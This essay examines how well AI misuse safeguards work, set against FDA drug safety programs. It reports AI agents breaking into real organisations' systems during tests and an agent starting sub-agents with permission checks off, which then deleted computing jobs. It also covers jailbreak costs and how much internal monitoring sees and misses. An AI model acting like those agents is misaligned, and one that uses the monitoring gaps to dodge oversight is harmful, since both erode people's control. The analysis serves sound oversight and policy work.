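Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time people spend on an attempt. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

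Safeguards affect this formula by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker could make 50 useful requests in 100 days on an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 200 days, the attacker needs 300 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then.

An invented example shows how the numbers combine. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and the safeguards triple the time that everything takes:

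| Time the person will spend | People | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 300 days | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.065 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

If each success would kill 1,000 people, the unguarded assistant adds 735 expected deaths a year and the guarded one adds 65. A developer with a threshold of 100 could release the guarded version. But if 10 of the 20 people were willing to spend 300 days, the guarded assistant would add 110 expected deaths a year and exceed the threshold. The red team's results would be the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how long a few unknown people would keep trying.

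In the last part of the argument, the developer keeps testing after release. If it predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. The researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be far too long for an attack that takes only a few days.

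Each link in this chain depends on an assumption that could fail:

| Link | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | They represent what real attackers would ask | Attackers choose a route that the experts overlooked |
| Red team | Its members are more capable than novices and have at least the same resources | Novices copy or buy a jailbreak that the red team never found |
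| Test conditions | The model and its safeguards work in the test as they will in use | The developer changes a filter, or the model behaves differently when tested |
| Effect of safeguards | They matter only by costing time, and attackers still make the same requests | Attackers skip the blocked questions and find those answers elsewhere |
| Attackers' behavior | Experts can estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist | There are too few past cases to check the estimates |
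| Estimate of risk | Attempts are independent of one another | One successful attacker teaches or inspires others |
| Threshold for action | A new jailbreak does not change how many people try, and the developer reacts within a month | News of the jailbreak attracts more attackers, or the developer hears of it too late |

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. They propose to compensate with cautious estimates, such as assuming more attackers than they expect. This can work when a developer knows which direction is cautious and roughly how far to adjust. But a developer that exaggerates every number will raise false alarms and withhold useful models.

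In Clymer and colleagues' example, the only evidence for several of the most important claims, including those about the attackers' behavior, is "expert assessment". Nobody has measured the harm with or without the assistant, so the conclusion is not outcome evidence, although it looks like it. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Unlike a bare statement that safeguards are sufficient, the calculation lets a critic change one number and see whether the conclusion still holds. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one of several. A developer could also argue, for example, that society has become better at withstanding the attack.

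### What the tests leave out

The people who test a safeguard may differ from those who will attack it. Anthropic chose its bounty hunters partly for their experience and ethical judgment, and a criminal with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep it rather than report it. The program also paid once a jailbreak drew out half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had little reason to look for a better one. But expert testers can also make a safeguard look weaker than it would be against most people. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and it does not check whether a novice could use the answers.

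Attackers also have more time than testers. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Clymer and colleagues recommend letting red teams search for months after release and allowing them to look for jailbreaks online or buy them.

Developers often change a system after testing it, sometimes because of the test. They may also offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI recommends assessing each major version they offer separately. Results for a chatbot may not apply to an agent that uses tools and acts on its own. The AI Security Institute reports that an exercise to attack such agents found 62,000 vulnerabilities.

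Finally, developers design many of the tests themselves. Anthropic chose the questions, the grading method and the definition of a serious weakness, and it changed the questions and the payments partway through the 2026 series, but it also published the unfavorable result from the experts outside the bounty. Outside evaluators reduce this problem but often depend on the company for access. SecureBio chose its own methods but needed OpenAI to supply the version in which it found the fault.

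Other researchers find jailbreaks independently of the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A developer may therefore not know about attacks that other people have already found.

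## What is known about whether AI safeguards work after release?

Very little is known about how often AI safeguards fail once people are using a model. Developers publish figures on the misuse they catch, but hardly any on how much goes undetected. The most informative evidence comes from accidents in which a safeguard was off or missing for months before anyone noticed. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which may only be because Anthropic has disclosed more of its failures than its competitors have.

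### The misuse that developers catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One hacker, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations. Suspected members of a criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Anthropic chose these cases for being notable rather than typical.

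Anthropic's investigators succeeded in each case, but in many of them the safeguards failed to stop the model from helping. In one case, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks.

We can't work out the miss rate from a list of caught cases. A developer that catches 100 operations may have missed 10 others or 10,000. If it catches 200 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the investigators may have got better at finding it.

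Anthropic found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. It notes that safeguards greatly reduce what these models will do for hackers. The safeguards may well have helped, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, so fewer people could misuse it. Attackers may have switched to Anthropic's other models, in which case the safeguards protected Fable without preventing much harm overall. The investigators may also have missed some cases.

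Anthropic also tries to estimate how much more harm attackers did with AI than they could have done without it. The estimate helps judge how dangerous a model is, but it isn't outcome evidence about the safeguards.

The company's figures on banned accounts have a similar gap, because they don't include an estimate for either period of how many accounts Anthropic should have banned but didn't. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The increase in reversals could mean that Anthropic was banning more people by mistake, or that more people with a good case were appealing.

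Developers hear more about wrongful refusals than about missed attacks, because users who are wrongly refused complain, while an attacker who gets past a filter has reason to keep quiet. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. It consulted experts and checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful content. Finding out what the filter misses in real use requires searching the conversations it allowed.

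### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic carried out a search of this kind after discovering that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. They were off from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

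A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could find the problem by checking the flags. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

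This is the closest thing to a published comparison between periods with and without a safeguard. Nothing clearly bad happened without the filter, but this is weak evidence that the filter prevents very little, because few people want to build a biological weapon and even a large group may contain none. By the rule of three, if none of 50,000 people misused the model, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as 1 in 17,000. Among 100 million users, that would be about 6,000 people.

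The finding also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could estimate this by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised the rating to low and wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a sensible conclusion, because the company had believed for eleven months that the filter was running.

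### Test environments connected to the internet

Several developers made a similar mistake with the environments where they test models' hacking skills. Testers usually turn off a model's safeguards against hacking to see what it can do. The main protection for everyone else is that the test environment has no connection to the outside world.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they recklessly pursued the task and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Still, no one would have been affected if the test environment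 had been isolated as intended.

This was an implementation failure. Someone needed to check whether the test environment could reach the internet, and more red-teaming of the model would not have fixed the problem.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have gone online. That search missed a group of transcripts, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR, and it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

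Checking whether a search finds known cases is good practice, but four cases aren't many. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

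An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute was different because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs a model took action against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Its normal safeguards were off, so the result indicates what they need to prevent but not whether they would succeed. Repeating the challenge in an isolated environment, with and without the safeguards, would help to show whether they work.

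### How much the monitors see

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to argue that a misaligned model would probably not cause a catastrophe. The monitors are AI models that look for signs of sabotage or deception when staff use Claude. According to ai.rud.is, they cover some kinds of use much better than others:

| Internal use of Claude | Share that the monitors check |
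|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All remaining traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitors checked 0.2% of the traffic in which the cybersecurity incidents happened. If each occurrence of a problem appears in only one exchange, the problem would have to occur about 1,500 times for the monitors to have a 95% chance of checking it at least once. Real incidents usually involve many exchanges, which improves the odds, but random checks at this rate are still a poor way to find rare events.

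People see only some of the exchanges that are checked. A second set of filters removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, reports that this second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real problems. These are among the few published figures on what an AI company's monitoring misses. They cover staff use of the models, so they don't measure how often Anthropic misses misuse by customers.

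Monitoring also did not detect some of the problems Anthropic disclosed. In one incident, an employee's AI agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. None of this was monitored, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent deleted other people's jobs by mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In another incident, contractors obtained an access key that let them use Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

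These cases weaken the argument that Anthropic would notice if something went badly wrong. As thezvi points out, the company did not notice that its test models could reach the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The cases don't prove that the monitoring is useless, since it may have caught other problems.

Outsiders have found further weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ways to do it, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic already knew of more serious weaknesses than any of these. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a similar exercise at OpenAI uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

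Anthropic is keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to make customer misuse easier to find. A series of requests can reveal an attack even if each one looks harmless, and Anthropic has caught several attacks this way. Some customers had chosen a service that keeps no data, so they lose some privacy under the change. But without stored conversations, a developer can't check what its filters missed.

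### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good.

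The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

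If the risk is low because AI agents are too limited to succeed at most harmful acts, a year without a disaster is almost no evidence that monitoring works. Suppose that agents inside a company attempt 100 seriously harmful acts a year, but only 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed without monitoring. The chance of a year with no successful attempts is then about 90% without monitoring, and about 99% with monitoring that stops nine attempts in ten.

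Now suppose that the company's next model would succeed in 1 attempt in 5. Monitoring would reduce the number of successful attempts from about 20 a year to about 2. How well the monitoring works now matters a great deal, but the weaker model's record gives the company hardly any evidence about it. The lenalidomide study had the same problem, because few of the drug's patients were likely to become pregnant even without a safety program.

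The limits on capability may not last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That study found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

METR's other reviews in 2026 also judged Anthropic's conclusions separately from the evidence for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted a missing answer as a no.

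In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI speeding up research. METR had much better access this time. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence.

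Anthropic defends this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of the evidence could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company shares it with evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions. In October it announced that a METR team was now among its embedded evaluators. The arrangement is a reasonable compromise, and the fourth test incident suggests that preparing evidence for outsiders can itself reveal problems.

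Anthropic is more confident than METR about the level of risk. It raised its misalignment rating from very low to low because of the cybersecurity incidents, but said its arguments "likely still support" the very low rating. Its case rests partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly, which is close to METR's reason, and partly on its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may be better at hiding their actions than it believes, and that their capabilities could change suddenly as they get larger.

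### The hold on new releases

Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on November 30, 2026, will last until the company develops better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants to do more testing so that bad actors can't easily misuse the models.

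Anthropic had made a similar decision earlier in the year. Tests before the release of Mythos 5 suggested a large increase in hacking ability, so the company kept the model from the general public until stronger filters were ready. It then released Fable 5, the same underlying model with more extensive filtering.

Anthropic announced the November hold and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model at the same time. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In *Anthropic has delayed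 its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

The hold is a rare case of a developer deciding that the condition for a release has not been met. It came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, when withholding products could be especially costly, so the concern is probably genuine. It also means that Anthropic does not automatically call the safeguards it has "sufficient".

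A promise to improve the filters does not set a standard for how good they have to be. If Anthropic ends the hold after a few months, outsiders will need to know how many dangerous requests the filters missed before and after the changes. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell whether the filters got better or the company became less cautious.

The hold also doesn't cover use inside the company. By July, Anthropic was using an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Withholding such a model prevents customers from misusing it, but staff can still give it access to sensitive systems, where the company depends on its internal monitoring.

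## How far does the drug record apply to AI?

The drug record is a good guide to collecting evidence about an AI safeguard, but not to how long to wait for it. AI safeguards face deliberate attackers, change within weeks, and in some cases guard against disasters that have never happened. But AI developers can test a safeguard thousands of times before release and record every request afterwards, which most drug companies could not do.

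### Disasters with no base rate

Drug regulators usually know what harm they are looking for and roughly how often it happens. Researchers could count how many veterans on clozapine developed severe neutropenia, but nobody can produce a similar figure for biological attacks planned with an AI model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider this difference perhaps the most important obstacle to regulating AI like drugs. Experts can describe some AI harms without being able to say how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined yet.

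Developers can't get outcome evidence for harms like these. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1% would take about 300 years without one. Developers also need more evidence before release, because waiting to learn from the first casualties, as drug regulators often have, would be unacceptable.

The best reply is to measure something that happens before the harm. Drug regulators do this with surrogate endpoints, such as tumor growth, which they can measure sooner than deaths. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields most or all new drugs now win approval this way. For an AI filter, the surrogate could be the number of dangerous requests that get a useful answer. Researchers can check whether patients whose tumors shrink live longer, but they can't check whether fewer dangerous answers mean fewer attacks if there have been no attacks. They could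 still use the number to tell whether the filter was getting better or worse. Some AI harms, such as fraud and hacking, are already common enough to count.

### Attackers as well as mistakes

An AI filter has to stop people who are trying to beat it, whereas a doctor who forgets a clozapine patient's blood test isn't trying to defeat the program, and the patient wants it to work. The opioid programs fell in between, because they also had to deal with drug diversion and illegal marketing. In general, a drug program that worked last year will probably work this year, but a filter may not. Good evidence about a filter therefore goes out of date sooner than the drug record would lead us to expect.

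Computer security is a better model for this part of the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on it for ongoing monitoring, coordinated disclosure of weaknesses and a duty on developers to patch them. The paper also suggests that AI companies should be liable for misuse, much as nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Such a rule would give developers a reason to fix weak safeguards. It might also discourage them from looking for failures that a court could use against them, unless the law required them to look.

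Attackers also make it harder to publish evidence, because a developer that describes exactly how its filter fails helps people get past it. Describing a drug's side effects doesn't make them more common. But outsiders can still judge unpublished evidence. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the FDA can demand full trial data and inspect a company's records, yet it releases only a summary after approval.

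### A product that keeps changing

A molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients over decades. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI has no such stable unit. A developer can retrain a model, and a customer can train it further or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so someone has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. If a developer's first report were due 18 months after release, the default for a REMS, it might describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

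Drug safety programs change too, though more slowly. Medical software changes more often, and the FDA has a procedure for it that AI regulators could borrow. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a company can submit a plan of expected changes and then make them without a new approval, although a new use still needs one.

Under a similar plan, an AI developer could retrain its filter whenever it liked, as long as each version passed an agreed set of attack tests and refused no more harmless requests than before. Giving the model access to laboratory equipment would require a new review. The tests would become outdated, so somebody would have to keep adding new attacks and hide some of them from the people training the filter.

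Rapid change also makes mistakes easier to correct. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine sold in 1937 that contained a poison used as antifreeze. Its manufacturer had tested it only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover it, and over 100 people had died by the time they finished. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. But if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so almost all the evidence has to come before release.

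### Trials before release, and records after it

New drugs typically go through three phases of human trials, starting with fewer than 100 people and ending with as many as 3,000, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests regulators use to see how a bank would cope with an imagined crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise miss an attack nobody has thought of, and a model may behave better during a test than in use.

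However, drug trials usually test the drug, not its safety program. The trial behind clozapine's approval showed that the drug helped patients, but it did not compare a restricted distribution system with an ordinary label. The FDA can impose ETASU without a trial showing that they work. The lack of trials in AI therefore makes it much harder to tell how dangerous a model is than how dangerous a drug is, but it is less of a disadvantage in judging safeguards, because most drug safeguards had no trials either.

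AI developers can test their safeguards better than drug companies could test theirs. They can run the same 10,000 attacks with the filter on and with it off, and repeat the comparison after every change. They can also test each layer separately, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the results are still proxy evidence. A closer equivalent to a drug trial would randomly assign novices to a guarded model, an unguarded model or no model, and measure how far each group got with a harmless task that resembled the dangerous one.

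After release, a developer that hosts its own model can record each request, the filter's decision and the model's answer, whereas clozapine's manufacturers had to depend on forms from doctors. The developer can then have people read a random sample of the conversations that the filter allowed.

Random samples alone are not enough to find rare failures, though. Suppose a filter allows 100 million requests a day, and reviewers read 3,000 of them without finding anything dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 could still be dangerous, or 100,000 a day. Reviewers would do better to read extra requests from the groups most likely to contain misuse, such as those the filter almost blocked, and then adjust their estimate for the oversampling. Even complete records would not show what people did with the answers.

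### Who can refuse a release

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company that needs approval will do more testing than it would otherwise choose to do, and that it has a reason to cooperate afterwards because it will want approval for its next drug. Since the FDA often failed to get the evidence it asked for even with this advantage, a voluntary system will probably get less.

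A regulator's power to refuse approval is much less useful once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose manufacturers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 studies for review. A law that let a regulator block AI models before release would not by itself ensure that developers completed the studies they had promised to do afterward.

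### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, makes one of the most detailed cases for such a law. It interviewed 20 experts and compared AI mainly with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It recommends requiring developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Because nobody has agreed on what the proof should be, the regulator would start with lighter requirements and set firmer thresholds as it learned more.

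The institute also wants continuing audits after release, reports of incidents and near misses, inspections, and powers to restrict or withdraw a model. It warns that companies can game one-off checks, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. It adds that the FDA's incident reports catch fewer risks than its reviews before sale and required monitoring. That comparison is a good argument against relying on incident reports for evidence after release, as the American state laws mostly do. But the REMS record suggests that a regulator can require monitoring for years and still not learn whether a safeguard works.

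*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on aircraft certification. The regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. An approved model would come with instructions for keeping it safe after release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that creating reliable experiments is a major challenge and urges researchers to start improving their methods before any such law takes effect.

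Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful, and think the conditions for this kind of regulation may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA began without the power to block new drugs. It gained that power in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could similarly start with registration and reporting rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell expect standard ways of reporting harms after release to take considerable time and investment to develop, as they did in medicine. They acknowledge that a gradual approach could be too slow if the worst harms come first.

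Opponents argue that requiring approval leads to deaths by delaying useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The article also argues that an approval system would favor large companies and could violate free speech rights. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays current. This comparison is misleading because the drug figure covers the whole process from discovery to registration, including laboratory work and trials.

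The argument about delay is stronger, and the patients who went without clozapine illustrate it well. But it is an argument against holding products back, not against studying them once they are on sale. The article supports voluntary testing, information-sharing and a rapid response to concrete threats, but it doesn't propose requiring any evidence after release.

American policy has moved back and forth on whether to treat AI models like drugs. In May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said that risky models should be released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2 expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). It set up a voluntary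 scheme under which the government may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

The government then restricted a model anyway, using export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable. Anthropic could not enforce that rule, so it shut the model down for weeks. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but argues that this informal system may be worse. Outsiders did not know what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, whereas the FDA has an established process and must give technical grounds for its decisions. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House had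 no plans to publish its framework for vetting models.

A Senate draft reported in September would go further and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Fable case suggests that this power will produce little public evidence about safeguards unless the law also requires the government to explain what it found.

### Which lessons carry over

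Isotretinoin's evaluators lacked a baseline, and the need for one is even stronger in AI, where a developer can lose its comparison within a year by retiring a model. Before release, the developer should measure what the model does without safeguards, then keep that version and the tests.

Evaluators still need to include people outside the system. Clozapine's forms missed many of them, and an AI developer could make the same mistake by measuring its filter only on its main service, as the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows. The developer also still needs to find out whom the safeguard wrongly blocks, including biologists and chemists who have stopped using the model.

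The FDA's timetable would not work for AI safeguards, because a report after 18 months or three years would come too late. The FDA's reason for ending the clozapine program does not apply either, because doctors can learn to test patients without being forced to, but attackers will keep attacking. So a long clean record is a weak reason to remove an AI filter. A better reason would be that something else now prevents the harm, such as reliable screening by the companies that sell DNA.

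## What standard of proof should a commitment have to meet, and who should judge it?

Before release, a safeguard should have to pass a test run by outsiders. The developer should then have to show by a fixed date that it works in real use. If that later evidence is bad or missing, the developer should have to withdraw the model, or at least disable its dangerous capabilities. An independent evaluator should judge the evidence, and the developer should neither choose that evaluator nor pay it directly. The fentanyl program could have met all the weaker standards while doctors were giving the drugs to thousands of patients who should not have received them.

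### Five possible standards

The *installation* standard requires the safeguard to be in place as described. It is the easiest standard to check and enforce, because an auditor can compare a company's records with its promise and get a yes or no answer. It also holds a company responsible only for what it controls, which addresses a concern the FDA raised about the opioid programs.

Under *leadership judgment*, a safeguard meets the standard if the company's leaders follow a set process and find it adequate. Leaders can see evidence that the company can't publish, and they can respond to a danger that nobody thought to write a test for. Anthropic's leaders held back new models in November 2026, although no rule required them to.

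*A fixed test* requires the safeguard to pass a test set in advance and run by outsiders. The company can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough, which many European drug companies could do. If someone else picks the testers, the company also can't choose ones who are likely to go easy on it.

*A reviewed safety case* requires the developer's argument for safety to pass independent review. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think it is safe. The developer has to argue that the system is safe enough, not just list the tests it ran. This suits harms that are too rare to count. In one example, the developer must show that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.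 By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 30 million years without such an event, so the developer has to rely on an argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little evidence of how well they work in other industries, although most practitioners consider them effective.

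*Provisional release* lets the developer release the model on the condition that it provides field evidence by a set date. The release ends if the evidence shows that the safeguard is failing, or if the developer provides none. The best evidence about a safeguard comes from real use, but a company that is already selling its product has little reason to collect that evidence unless it could lose permission to sell.

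### The fentanyl program under each standard

The fentanyl program would have met the installation standard for years. Doctors and pharmacies enrolled, the early reports were timely and complete, and by September 2019 the FDA had not found that any manufacturer had violated the program. *Study Evaluates How an Opioid's REMS Did Not Work as Intended* (Brennan, 2019) notes that, despite the plan for penalties, there were no reports of anyone being removed for inappropriate prescribing. A strict auditor might have objected to this, but one who checked only that the plan existed would have passed the program.

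The companies' executives would probably have passed the program too if the decision had been theirs. We can't know that, but they had good survey scores and a commercial reason to be satisfied with them.

With a fixed test, the verdict would have depended on what the test measured. The program easily beat the surveys' 65% pass mark on the most important message. Caleb Alexander, one of the researchers who obtained the FDA's files, said that the agency and the companies "overly relied on surveys" (Medical Xpress, 2019). If the test had allowed at most 5% of patients to be non-tolerant, the program would have failed badly, since later estimates ranged from about a third to over half. The program would have passed a test that required only an improvement, because Fleischman and colleagues found a lasting fall in the share of prescriptions going to non-tolerant patients. Whoever chooses the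 measure can therefore influence the verdict more than whoever runs the test.

It is harder to say how a safety case would have fared. The manufacturers would have argued that training teaches doctors about tolerance and that doctors who know about it prescribe carefully. A good reviewer would have challenged the second claim, since education had already failed to keep earlier fentanyl products from the wrong patients. The reviewer should also have objected when the patient agreement stopped requiring doctors to declare that the patient was tolerant. But independent reviewers can also accept a bad argument. The FDA's experts were independent of the manufacturers, and the agency still approved both the program and the new wording.

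Under provisional release, the FDA could have approved the program in December 2011 and demanded figures on tolerance by March 2014, two years after the program took full effect. The manufacturers had no usable figures by then, and if that had still been true under this rule, the approval would have ended. More likely, the threat of losing approval would have made them analyze insurance claims in time and discover the problem. In reality, the FDA asked for that analysis in August 2015 and approved major changes in December 2020.

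Ending the approval immediately would have left cancer patients in pain. The FDA could instead have closed the program to new patients and let existing ones continue, which is how the program wound down in 2024 after the manufacturers stopped production.

### A biological misuse filter under each standard

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a useful AI example because the company has published a lot about them, including their failures. One of those failures involved installation, the easiest standard to meet. The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on the contractor platforms for eleven months. If Anthropic had promised to protect every platform, it would have been breaking that promise without knowing it. An auditor could have found the gap by sending a forbidden request through each platform.

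Anthropic's leaders used their own judgment to decide that the filters passed, and they approved one release after another while the gap went unnoticed. Even a careful process can't correct for a fact that none of the decision-makers know.

With a fixed test, the result again depends on the pass mark:

- If the filter must have no universal jailbreak, it would probably fail, because the AI Security Institute had found one in every system it had examined by December 2025.
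- If a jailbreak must cost at least $10,000, Claude Fable 5 passed in July 2026, when FAR.AI found none below an estimated $14,000.
- If a jailbreak must cost at least $30,000, the limit on a novice's budget in Clymer and colleagues' example, the result is undetermined, because the true cost could be on either side of that figure.

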